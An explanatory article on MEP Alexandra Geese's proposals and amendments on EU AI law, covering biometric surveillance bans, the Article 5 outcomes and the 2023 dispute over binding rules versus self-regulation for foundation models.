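# Alexandra Geese's positions on the EU AI Act and general-purpose AI models

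## Alexandra Geese's role in European AI law and her early proposals

Alexandra Geese is a German politician of Alliance 90/The Greens who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. She belongs to Greens/EFA, the group of Green and regionalist parties, and works mainly on digital policy. The EU's law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 or the AI Act, was developed during her first term. She wrote an early parliamentary text on what such a law should contain and later signed almost 300 amendments to the Act, but she was not one of its negotiators.

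Geese grew up in Bonn, lived in Italy for 22 years and worked as a conference interpreter, most recently at the European Parliament. From 2019 to 2024 she was a full member of its budget committee and its committee on the internal market and consumer protection, according to *Alexandra Geese*, a profile by the German Greens' Heinrich Böll Foundation. In 2020 she joined the special committee on artificial intelligence, a temporary body that studied the subject but could not amend laws. EIGE's *Alexandra Geese*, a profile by the EU's gender equality institute, lists her as the Greens' coordinator on that committee. According to the same profile, her main legislative work in those years was handling the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for her group. Since the 2024 election she has sat on the industry and women's rights committees and been a substitute member of the internal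 market committee, according to Greens/EFA's *Alexandra Geese*. She later also became co-chair of the group's digital steering group.

### How the AI Act came about

In most fields, only the European Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament and the Council, where the member-state governments sit, each amend the proposal, and it becomes law when both approve the same text. In Parliament, a committee handles the details. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's position, and each of the other political groups appoints a shadow rapporteur to negotiate on its behalf. Other members can table amendments, but the rapporteur and the shadows decide which ideas go into the compromise text. They also represent Parliament in the trilogue, the closed talks with the Council and the Commission.

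Two committees shared responsibility for the AI Act, so it had two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Greens/EFA had a negotiator in each committee, Kim van Sparrentak for the internal market and Sergey Lagodinsky for civil liberties. Geese held none of these roles, but she could vote, table amendments and use any influence she had within her group.

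| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| April 2022 | Benifei and Tudorache present their draft report |
| June 2022 | Members table their amendments |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council strike a deal in trilogue |
| March and May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, approve the final text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

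The Act sorts AI mostly by use. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as some forms of social scoring. Companies may sell high-risk systems, for example in hiring or policing, only if the systems meet strict requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. A third group faces mainly transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces hardly any new duties. General-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly because they can serve many uses, and the negotiators gave them separate rules.

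### The 2020 opinion

Parliament cannot propose a law, but it can formally ask the Commission for one. In 2020 its legal affairs committee was preparing a request for an ethical framework for AI, and other committees contributed opinions. Geese was rapporteur for the internal market committee's opinion, which was her first full statement on AI law and came nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

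It exists in two versions. Her draft, which had thirteen numbered paragraphs, appeared on Discuto (2020), a website where the public could comment on each paragraph until 17 May. The committee adopted a much longer text on 7 July, by 39 votes to 1 with 4 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) prints that text in full. The vote against and the four abstentions all came from members of Identity and Democracy, a far-right group. Christian Democrats, liberals and conservatives voted for the text after making substantial changes to it.

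Geese also proposed amendments to the draft. Parltrack, a public database of parliamentary records, has a page titled *195 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2020/2012(INL)*, which covers her proposals for both the opinion and the legal affairs committee's main report. The page does not show who else signed them.

Her draft covered "algorithmic systems", a wider term than AI, and applied whenever a consumer in the EU used or was subject to such a system, regardless of where the company was based. She then added rule-based systems by amendment. The wider term matters because a welfare office can treat people unfairly with a fixed points formula as well as with machine learning. The committee kept both terms. The Act is narrower, since it defines AI systems by their capacity to infer outputs from inputs, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. The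 Act's geographic scope is close to what she asked for, since it covers foreign providers that sell in the EU or whose systems' output people use there.

Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, argued most fully for limiting new rules. Her proposals, in Parltrack's *19 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2020/2012(INL)*, build on existing laws on product safety, privacy and the environment. She wanted the Commission to look for gaps in those laws first and to avoid any act that would "double, overlap or contradict" them. She also wanted obligations precise enough for companies to carry out, and mandatory ethics rules only against practices that undoubtedly undermine fundamental rights. In Parltrack's *37 Amendments of Marion WALSMANN related to 2020/2012(INL)* (2020), Marion Walsmann, a German Christian Democrat, pressed for legal certainty and less red tape for small firms.

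This criticism has some merit, because a company cannot comply with a duty to be "fair" until somebody tells it what to measure. Geese's draft consisted mostly of general aims, although it was a request for a law rather than the law itself. Geese started from the opposite premise, citing in one amendment "serious concerns" that existing law was not fit for purpose. The committee took neither side and asked the Commission to examine existing law for gaps. The legal affairs committee's report includes both views in neighbouring recitals. One mentions concerns that current law may no longer be fit for purpose, and the next warns against over-regulation and uses Walsmann's wording, "only closing existing legal loopholes".

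Geese proposed that legal duties should rise with the level of risk, with no additional duties at the lowest level. A system that could harm someone, affect their access to resources or concern their participation in society could never count as lowest-risk. She added a top category by amendment, whose applications "should be deemed illegal". Hahn wanted duties to rise only with "proven" risk, which would put the burden of proof on regulators, who would have to demonstrate a risk before imposing a duty. Under Geese's version, a reasoned assessment would be enough.

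The committee kept the reference to "identified" risk, as Geese wanted, but left out the sentence on illegality that she had sought. In the protected category, it replaced "access to resources", which could cover a bank loan or a flat, with access to public benefits, but added potential breaches of a person's rights.

She also proposed measuring risk by combining the severity of possible damage with its probability. Severity included the number of people affected and effects on elections or energy use. Probability depended on the algorithm's part in the decision, how dependent people were on the service, and whether anyone could reverse the outcome. The opinion her committee adopted refers only to "clear criteria and indicators". The final Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and its test for adding new high-risk uses includes dependence and reversibility. This closely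 matches her proposal but is weak evidence of her influence, because product safety ordinarily defines risk by severity and probability, and her own committee had left out her list.

**Data and discrimination.** The draft called for rules on the quality of data sets, "especially regarding the representativeness of training data", and on removing bias from them. The reasoning is that a system learns from the records it is trained on. If they contain few women, it will tend to work worse for women, and if they contain years of biased hiring decisions, it will learn to judge new applicants with the same bias. An amendment to the main report under Geese's name stated that bias in software, algorithms and data "can cause manifest harm to individuals and to society". She also co-hosted a Greens/EFA event on the subject. Its announcement, *Automated Discrimination*, named women, people of colour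 and poor people as those at risk.

Representative data solves only part of this problem, because even complete and accurate data from a discriminatory past reflects that discrimination. The 2022 amendments to the AI Act went further on this than the 2020 draft. The Commission had written that "technical inaccuracies" in biometric identification could lead to biased results. The amendment in Parltrack's *297 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022) adds two other causes of bias, design decisions (conscious or not) and training data "which codify and reinforce structural inequalities". If that is right, better accuracy alone will not remove the harm.

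In 2020 the committee kept the demand for representative data, added "where possible" to the demand to remove bias, and gave authorities the power to audit data sets. Hahn had wanted the paragraph to begin with unlocking large amounts of good training data, and the adopted text asks for high-quality data but not for large amounts. Of the opinion's demands, this one is the most recognizable in the Act. Article 10 requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also check for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take measures against them. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, a limit that Geese's paragraph did not have.

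Where public money had helped to pay for a system, Geese wanted its code, its non-personal data and the trained model to be "public by default". Two members moved to delete this, apparently for different reasons. Arba Kokalari, from Sweden's centre-right Moderate Party, sought to protect intellectual property and spare small firms in her other amendments, listed in Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Arba KOKALARI related to 2020/2012(INL)* (2020). Parltrack's *12 Amendments of Marco CAMPOMENOSI related to 2020/2012(INL)* (2020) shows that Campomenosi, of Italy's Lega, demanded public code from projects with a non-European company in the consortium, so he did not oppose openness as such. The paragraph survived, but in a form that obliges nobody. The new wording replaced "should" with "could" and applied only where public money had contributed "significantly" and the developer agreed. The AI Act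 contains no such rule.

Geese proposed a national supervisory authority in every member state, with full access to documentation, algorithms and data sets. Above these authorities would be a European structure for guidance and expertise, and a European market surveillance board. When countries disagreed about a system used in more than one of them, the board would decide by qualified majority in a secret vote.

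Campomenosi wanted to delete both European bodies. Kokalari wanted to replace the board with a call on the Commission to ensure that every country enforced the law. Hahn mentioned a board only as one possible means of coordination, and Walsmann wanted the guidance structure to consist of national authorities. The adopted opinion keeps a board made up of national authorities, but without voting rules or the power to settle disputes. It turns the guidance structure into a "centre of expertise" that should build on existing bodies as far as possible. It also replaces full access for authorities with access that respects trade secrets, a condition Hahn had requested. The opinion includes Geese's additions that national authorities need sufficient funding and that the centre's leadership should be diverse and gender-balanced because algorithmic systems disproportionately affect women and minorities.

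The Act created a European Artificial Intelligence Board, with one representative per country, to advise and coordinate. If one national authority objects to another's measure against an AI system, the Commission decides. The Act therefore gives a European body the job of settling such disputes, as Geese's draft proposed, but that body is the Commission rather than a board of national regulators.

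Parliament adopted the full request to the Commission on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The Commission's April 2021 proposal cites that resolution in its fifth recital. This citation is the only documented link between Geese's opinion and the Act, and it is a weak one because seven committees contributed to the resolution and the citation concerns ethical principles in general.

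### Her amendments to the AI Act

Parltrack counts 297 amendments to the Act itself under Geese's name, from June 2022. In the European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023), which the two committees prepared for their vote in May 2023, fourteen of the entries on Articles 1 and 2 carry her name. All fourteen also name van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky and Alviina Alametsä, a Finnish Green, and van Sparrentak is always listed first. If the rest follow the same pattern, and there is no obvious reason to think otherwise, the 297 are the Greens' joint package. They are good evidence of what Geese was willing to sign, but not of what she drafted herself.

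The same list shows that a single amendment matters little by that stage. All fourteen would fall as soon as the committees adopted one compromise text on the two articles, which the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs negotiated. One of the fourteen was identical to an amendment by the rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache. Another would have deleted the exemption for military AI, but the final Act kept it.

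Many of the other amendments return to themes of the 2020 opinion. They would have made harm to the environment, democracy and the rule of law a ground for classing a system as high-risk, alongside harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. They also included calls for AI systems, especially high-risk ones, to be designed to measure and reduce their use of energy and other resources. The 2022 amendments named the practices that belonged in the top category, which Geese had written in 2020 should be illegal without saying what it covered.

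## Banning biometric mass surveillance and other uses of AI

The most prominent of those practices was face recognition in public places, which Geese had opposed before the Commission proposed the AI Act. On 15 April 2021 she and 39 other members wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and five of her colleagues. A January draft of the law had leaked two days earlier, according to Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021). Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of civil society groups, uses "biometric mass surveillance" to mean untargeted biometric monitoring of people in public.

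Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with Greens/EFA, signed first. The other names are in alphabetical order, so Breyer was probably the initiator. Van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky also signed, as did Svenja Hahn, the liberal who had resisted much of Geese's 2020 opinion. No one from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, signed.

### The letter's argument

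The leaked draft contained a ban on indiscriminate surveillance. The signatories welcomed it but argued that its wording would ban almost nothing, because it referred to surveillance of "all natural persons" and no system watches everyone on earth. They wanted the ban to cover any untargeted surveillance, however many people it reached. They read "all natural persons" very literally, and a judge might have taken it to mean everyone within range of the cameras. Still, any company facing a fine would have argued for the literal reading, and a small change in wording would have fixed the problem.

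The draft's public security exemption, which covered public authorities and private firms acting for them, was a more serious flaw. Governments usually justify mass surveillance on public security grounds, so the exemption would have lifted the ban where it mattered most. The signatories pointed to the Data Retention Directive, an EU law that made telecoms companies store data on everyone's communications until the EU's Court of Justice annulled it.

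They also feared that the AI Act would permit face recognition that data protection law forbids. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, and one exception covers processing that a law allows for reasons of substantial public interest. The leaked draft set conditions for face recognition in public places. A government could have argued that these conditions amounted to such a law and therefore authorised the technology, although they were meant to restrain it.

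Finally, the members asked the Commission to prohibit software that infers gender, sexuality, ethnicity, health or disability. They objected that it forces people into crude categories and that police can use its results to single out whole groups. The second objection applies even when the software is right, since a correct guess that somebody is gay can do more harm than a wrong one. The members also said that most citizens wanted a ban on biometric mass surveillance, but cited no poll.

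The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April, banned live face recognition by police in public places, with three exceptions, but left out the general ban on indiscriminate surveillance. In her reply to the letter, von der Leyen defended face recognition as a way to look for missing children and criminal suspects, according to Patrick Breyer's press release *AI proposal*. In October Parliament sided with the critics. Its non-binding resolution on AI in criminal justice called for a ban on any police use of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places, as Greens/EFA's *Europäisches Parlament stimmt für Verbot biometrischer Massenüberwachung* (2021) reported.

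### What the 2022 amendments would have banned

The Greens' joint amendments of June 2022, which Geese signed, went well beyond the letter. Their changes to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, set out most clearly what Article 5 was to prohibit and why. The recital amendments that Parltrack lists under Geese's name delete the Commission's three exceptions for live identification and the paragraphs on judicial approval, leaving a short statement that remote biometric identification of individuals "should therefore be prohibited".

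That ban would have applied to companies as well as police, and to online spaces such as game worlds as well as streets. It would also have covered "post" identification, in which police search recordings afterwards. The Commission had considered live identification more dangerous because it leaves little time to check a match. The amendments described identification from recordings as a "surveillance time machine" that could track people's movements and contacts far into the past. For example, police who hold a year of footage from a city square could work out who attended every demonstration there.

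The amendments would also have banned:

- emotion recognition, with a possible exception for therapeutic or assistive tools for personal use, if their makers could prove clinical validity
- predictions of crime based on profiles of individuals or groups
- social scoring by companies as well as by public authorities
- constant monitoring of workers, and software that watches pupils during exams
- AI that assesses creditworthiness or decides whether to refuse or withdraw welfare benefits

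Courts would have had to reject any data that came from a banned practice.

The ban on credit scoring is the hardest of these to defend. Banks have to judge whether a borrower can repay, and a loan officer can discriminate as easily as a program while leaving less of a record for an auditor. The strict data and oversight requirements the Commission had proposed seem a better way to address discrimination. Another amendment would have forbidden systems usable for "intrusive monitoring and flagging" to detect fraud. Depending on how courts read "intrusive", it might have banned the alerts banks use to protect their customers.

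### The case for police exceptions

The EPP wanted to restore the Commission's exceptions allowing live identification to search for a missing person, locate a suspect in a serious crime or prevent a terrorist attack. Geoffroy Didier, a French member of the group, accused the other side of putting ideology before safety. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch colleague, called the Commission's approach "very balanced" because it allowed the technology only in very targeted situations. Both spoke in the debate of 13 June 2023, which Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’* describes.

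Despite the rhetoric, the argument against a total ban is strong. When somebody abducts a child, the first hours matter, the station cameras are already running, and no guard can watch fifty screens. Judges in many countries can already let police tap a suspect's phone or search a home, which most people would find more intrusive than a camera comparing their face with a photograph. On this view, a total ban treats face recognition as worse than measures that harm people more.

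Member-state governments offered detailed safeguards. Their negotiating text, which Henning published in full in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, required a judge's approval before each live use. In an emergency, police could start without approval and apply for it within 48 hours. If the judge refused, they would have to stop at once and delete the results. Each use had to be limited in time, place and the people sought, and no judge could decide against someone based on a match alone.

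In *Historic vote* (2023), Patrick Breyer answered that police looking for one person still have to scan everybody. He added that many people are always wanted under judicial warrants, so the exceptions would permit permanent surveillance. He also said that false alarm rates reach 99%, but the statement gives no source.

### A worked example: cameras at a railway station

The following calculation, which uses assumed figures chosen for easy arithmetic, shows when each side is right about errors. Suppose 100,000 people pass a station's cameras in a day, and the software compares each face with every face on a watch list. It wrongly matches two different people once in 10 million comparisons, and it recognises 90% of the listed people who walk past. The expected number of false alarms per day is then the number of people passing the cameras times the length of the list, divided by 10 million.

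In one case, police are searching for one abducted child who, based on a tip, has a 50% chance of passing through this station today. In the other, they are searching for 10,000 wanted people from across the country, one of whom passes through on an average day.

| | One child, with a tip | 10,000 wanted people |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per day | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Expected false alarms per day | 0.01 | 100 |
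| Expected correct alarms per day | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Share of alarms that are false | about 2% | about 99% |

The software is equally good in both cases. With the long list, it raises a false alarm for one passenger in a thousand, yet 99% of its alarms are false because almost nobody who walks past is on the list. Breyer's figure is therefore plausible as a share of alarms, but it does not mean the software gets 99% of faces wrong.

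The tip matters as much as the short list. Without the tip, the child's chance of passing this station might be one in 10,000, and 99% of alarms would again be false. Police could tolerate that, because there would still be only one false alarm every hundred days. A hundred false alarms a day would be harder to tolerate, although an officer could dismiss many of them by comparing the two pictures before stopping anyone.

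So the argument from errors is strong against long watch lists and weak against a search for one child. The objection that police scan everybody applies to both, because the cameras read all 100,000 faces either way, and better software would not change that. How much this objection matters depends on how far one trusts the limits to hold once the equipment is in place, since police could go from searching for one child to checking a long watch list by loading more names.

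### Parliament's votes in June 2023

Parliament's committees rejected live identification with exceptions on 11 May 2023, but the EPP obtained an exception for recordings. It then surprised the other groups by retabling its amendments on live identification for the plenary. The amendments failed on 14 June, and Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

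Parliament's position was to ban all live biometric identification in public places. According to *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023), police could search recordings only to prosecute serious crimes and only with a judge's approval. Parliament also wanted to ban biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, predictive policing and the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or security cameras to build databases. It would have banned emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education. The Greens got much of what they had asked for, but not a complete ban on searching recordings.

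A ban on automated behavioural surveillance failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions, so fifteen members switching sides would have reversed the result. Such software detects conduct that its makers have classed as suspicious, such as loitering on a platform, and does not need to identify the person. Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) nevertheless announced that members had voted to "fully ban biometric mass surveillance" in public spaces. This overstated the outcome, given this defeat and the exception for recordings. Agence Europe and Breyer give only the vote totals, not how Geese voted.

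### The final Article 5

In the trilogue, the governments wanted fewer bans and more exceptions for the police. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), the final Article 5 contains eight bans, and Parliament voted in March 2026 to add a ban on "nudifier" apps. The table compares the main results with the 2022 amendments.

| Use of AI | Amendments under Geese's name | Final Act |
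|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public places | Ban | Ban with three exceptions |
| Live identification by companies | Ban | High-risk; the GDPR also applies |
| Identification from recordings | Ban | High-risk, with extra conditions for police |
| Emotion recognition | Ban, with a possible exception for personal therapeutic or assistive tools | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |
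| Predicting crime | Ban on predictions about individuals or groups | Ban only for individuals, and only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Social scoring | Ban for authorities and companies | Ban for both, if the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate disadvantages |
| Credit scores and welfare decisions | Ban | High-risk |
| Monitoring workers and exam candidates | Ban | High-risk |

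Police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in sixteen kinds of serious crime. The governments' text had listed nineteen, including arson, computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police have 24 hours to apply for approval, half the time the governments had sought. They may look only for "specifically targeted" individuals, but the Act sets no maximum number, so in the station example, whoever approves the search decides how long the list can be.

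The Act addresses the concern in the letter about creating a legal basis. According to a recital, the Act is not meant to provide a legal basis for police to process personal data. Police can use the exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and otherwise the full ban applies.

The limits on "post" identification, in which police search recordings, became looser after the political deal of December 2023. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, said that police would search recordings only for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. The final text no longer requires the crime to be serious, a change that Patrick Breyer's *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* attacked before the final vote. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reported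 Hahn's complaint that police would be able to search recordings without a court's approval, which was not part of the December deal.

Hahn's complaint is largely right. Police normally need approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, but not when they first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. That exemption would cover running a shop camera's picture of a thief through a database, which is probably among the most common police uses. The Act does forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a genuine threat of one or a specific missing person. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, considers the reference to a threat too vague to restrain anyone. It and sixteen other organisations urged the German government to use its freedom to pass stricter national rules.

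**Sensitive traits and emotions.** The governments wanted police to be able to sort people by ethnicity, religion or political opinion where the trait was directly linked to a specific crime. The final ban covers systems that infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data. It does not list gender, health or disability, which the April 2021 letter had named. A loosely worded exemption for sorting biometric data in law enforcement also gives the governments part of what they asked for. The final rules on emotion recognition follow the governments' position almost word for word. Police and border guards may use the technology under the high-risk rules, even though Parliament had voted to ban both uses.

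Greens/EFA welcomed the Act as a "historic step towards ethical AI governance" in a press release that lists Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak as the members responsible. The digital rights network EDRi, which had campaigned for the same bans, judged them "full of holes" in *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*. Geese has no traceable public verdict on the final biometric rules. Her only traceable statements on the subject from 2021 to 2024 are the letter and the amendments.

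## Foundation models: binding rules or self-regulation

The other big dispute of late 2023 concerned foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. One example is GPT-4, the large model behind ChatGPT. Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that make these models, while France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct. Geese took no traceable public position during the dispute, so the best evidence of her views is the amendments she had signed earlier. That evidence is imperfect, because the Greens tabled the amendments in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out.

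Her proposed changes to the recitals and to the requirements for high-risk systems, which Parltrack lists, set no duties specifically for general-purpose models, though a few come close. One would have made the European AI Board, rather than national authorities, the supervisor of very large companies. Another would have acknowledged that open-source developers may have "little to no control" over what others do with their software. A third would have let a company demand a fix from the provider if it found that a high-risk system broke the law. Applied to foundation models, the second would excuse the original developer, whereas the third would hold it responsible.

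### Parliament's version

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for foundation models. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 added them in a new Article 28b. Before releasing a model, its maker would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, and document those it could not remove
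- control the quality of the training data and check it for bias
- test the model's performance, safety and security, for example with independent experts
- limit and measure its energy use
- give the companies building on it enough documentation to meet their own duties
- register it in an EU database

Makers of generative models would also have had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would have applied to every foundation model, including small and open-source ones.

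The governments had agreed on a looser approach in 2022, before most of them had thought much about chatbots. In an answer to the Bundestag, the German government said it might have to adjust its position at short notice during the trilogue, including on generative AI. By mid-November 2023 Spain, which was chairing the Council, had proposed a compromise. Basic transparency and documentation duties would apply to all foundation models, and more demanding duties only to models in use at scale, according to Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*.

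### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, also opposed the middle way. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* describes how Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a technical meeting two hours early on 9 November because several governments now opposed any rules for foundation models. About ten days later, the press obtained a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation".

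Under the plan from France, Germany and Italy, model makers would follow a code of conduct based on principles the G7 had agreed. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, model makers would publish a data sheet for each model with its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. The law would cover AI systems and their uses, but not the underlying models. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first.

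The case for self-regulation was stronger than its critics allowed. Sorting AI by use, as the Act does, works badly for foundation models, because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and only the second use can deprive somebody of a job. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued that a model's size does not measure its risk, and that its maker cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of everything others build on it. Regulators also had few agreed tests for a model's safety in 2023. The three governments objected to writing "untested norms" into law, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), and a code is easier to correct than a statute. The Act's history supports them on this point, since ChatGPT had made the Commission's proposal outdated within two years.

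They also feared that binding rules would hurt European companies. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, were trying to compete with OpenAI and Google on far less money. Much of the cost of documenting and testing a model is fixed. A hypothetical bill of €2 million would be negligible for Google but could pay a start-up's researchers for months. If the European companies gave up, European businesses and governments would depend on American models, and the EU would have less say over how those models worked.

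Robert Habeck, a Green like Geese, was Germany's economy minister at the time. His ministry shared the lead on Germany's position with the justice ministry under Marco Buschmann, a liberal, so the paper was coalition policy rather than Green policy. Steffi Lemke, the Green consumer protection minister, later defended the finished Act as protection against the risks of AI, according to stol.it's *EU regelt Künstliche Intelligenz*. Habeck's and Lemke's positions are not evidence of what Geese thought.

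### The replies

Critics of the paper argued that a company using somebody else's model often cannot fix the model's flaws. Suppose a start-up builds a hiring tool on a model it rents from OpenAI. The tool is high-risk, so the start-up must check it for bias. It can submit identical applications under male and female names and compare the scores, but it has never seen the training data and cannot retrain the model. If the tool marks down women who have taken parental leave, the start-up can filter the results or add instructions, but it depends on OpenAI for any further fix.

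This is a good argument for making the developer hand over information and fix faults, but a weaker one for making it anticipate every misuse, where Bitkom's objection holds. The data sheets in the joint paper would have supplied some of the information, although at first nobody could have punished a company for a poor one. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes between the companies that make a model, fine-tune it, build it into a product and use the product, and the duties would have to be divided in roughly the same way. The 2022 amendment on faulty high-risk systems rests on the same reasoning, although Geese did not make this argument about foundation models.

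Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, criticized the voluntary part. At a briefing by the Science Media Center (2023), he pointed out that a company that tires of self-regulation can leave, as Twitter did under Elon Musk. Twitter had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation that May. Under the three governments' proposal, the code would be "mandatory" and sanctions might follow later, but legislators would still have had to pass a law to create those sanctions, probably after a company had already broken its promises.

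Geese has no traceable statement on this point either, but the amendments she signed reflect little trust in companies checking themselves. The Commission wanted most providers of high-risk systems to certify their own compliance, while the amendments called for outside assessors and for an independent body to measure a system's accuracy.

A further objection was that an exemption would mainly help the largest American companies. They made the most capable models in 2023, so strict duties for such models would have fallen on them first. The strength of this objection depends on which rules the exemption would have replaced. Parliament's version covered every foundation model, so Mistral had a real complaint about it. The Spanish version reserved the demanding duties for models in use at scale, so compared with that version, the joint paper would have spared OpenAI and Google far more than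 Mistral. The joint paper might also have hurt other European companies, because the start-up with the hiring tool would have had the legal duties while its American supplier had none. Geese's amendment on supervising very large companies shows that she cared about their power, but she is not on record as making this argument.

### Who persuaded the governments?

Tech Policy Press attributed the change of course to pressure from national AI companies. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) put more weight on the large American firms. Both infer influence mainly from who stood to gain, who had spoken up and when the governments moved.

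Bitkom backed the joint paper, and the main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier plan. Table.Media reported the letter on 17 November, eight days after the meeting broke up, so it cannot have caused the governments' change of course, although earlier private contacts may have. Mistral also had good access in Paris through Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising the company.

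But access and timing do not show that a government would otherwise have decided differently. The French and German governments had their own reasons to want a national AI champion, and would probably have worried about Mistral and Aleph Alpha without prompting. Better evidence would be drafts or letters containing company wording that later appeared in the paper.

The two explanations are also hard to separate because European and American companies wanted much the same thing. In late February 2024, after the member states had approved the final text, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. Critics took this as proof that the talk of European champions had been a front for American interests. The deal does show that Mistral was less of an alternative to the American companies than its defenders had suggested, but not that Microsoft had any part in what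 Mistral told the French government in November.

### The compromise

Parliament and the governments agreed on two tiers in December 2023. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models".

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
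| Form of the rules | Law | Code of conduct | Law, with a code of practice to show compliance |
| Information for companies building on the model | Required | Public data sheet | Required, with an exemption for some open-source models |
| Testing for risks and reducing them | Required for all models | No legal duty | Required only for models with systemic risk |
| Sanctions | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

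Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, must also test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

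Open-source models are exempt from the first two of the basic duties if their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), architecture and instructions for use are public, unless they carry systemic risk. The rationale that people can examine such a model for themselves is only partly true, because anyone can test published weights, but the weights do not reveal what the developer trained on or which problems it found before release. However, a university group that gives its model away has no customers to pay for the paperwork. The exemption also matches the 2022 amendment on open source that Geese signed more closely than Parliament's own position did. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) counted the treatment of open source among the deal's weak points.

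The public learns little from most of these duties. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act* counts 31 requirements for model developers, 87% of which are disclosures, but only one requires a company to disclose anything publicly. Parliament's database would have given outsiders more information.

Hacker told the Science Media Center (2024) in January that the three governments' fundamental opposition had very probably failed, and that the text was far from perfect but better than no rules. The German economy ministry (BMWK, 2024) said that the duties were "limited", not least because of Germany's advocacy. Both are right, because the duties became binding, which the joint paper had opposed, but the costly ones applied to only a handful of models.

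Industry was divided. Bitkom (2023) complained that the deal went too far on generative AI and hampered companies. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, welcomed it in *EU AI Act* (2023) as a step towards legal certainty.

### Where the line falls

The Act presumes systemic risk when a provider has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation for the total is:

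training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is 10% below the threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens, it would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold, although users would probably not notice much difference between the two models.

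Mistral's first model, with about 7 billion parameters, would have needed more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, far more than anyone was using. When the negotiators reached the deal, the Commission expected the threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. This supports the view that exempting the most capable models would mostly have helped American companies, at least in 2023.

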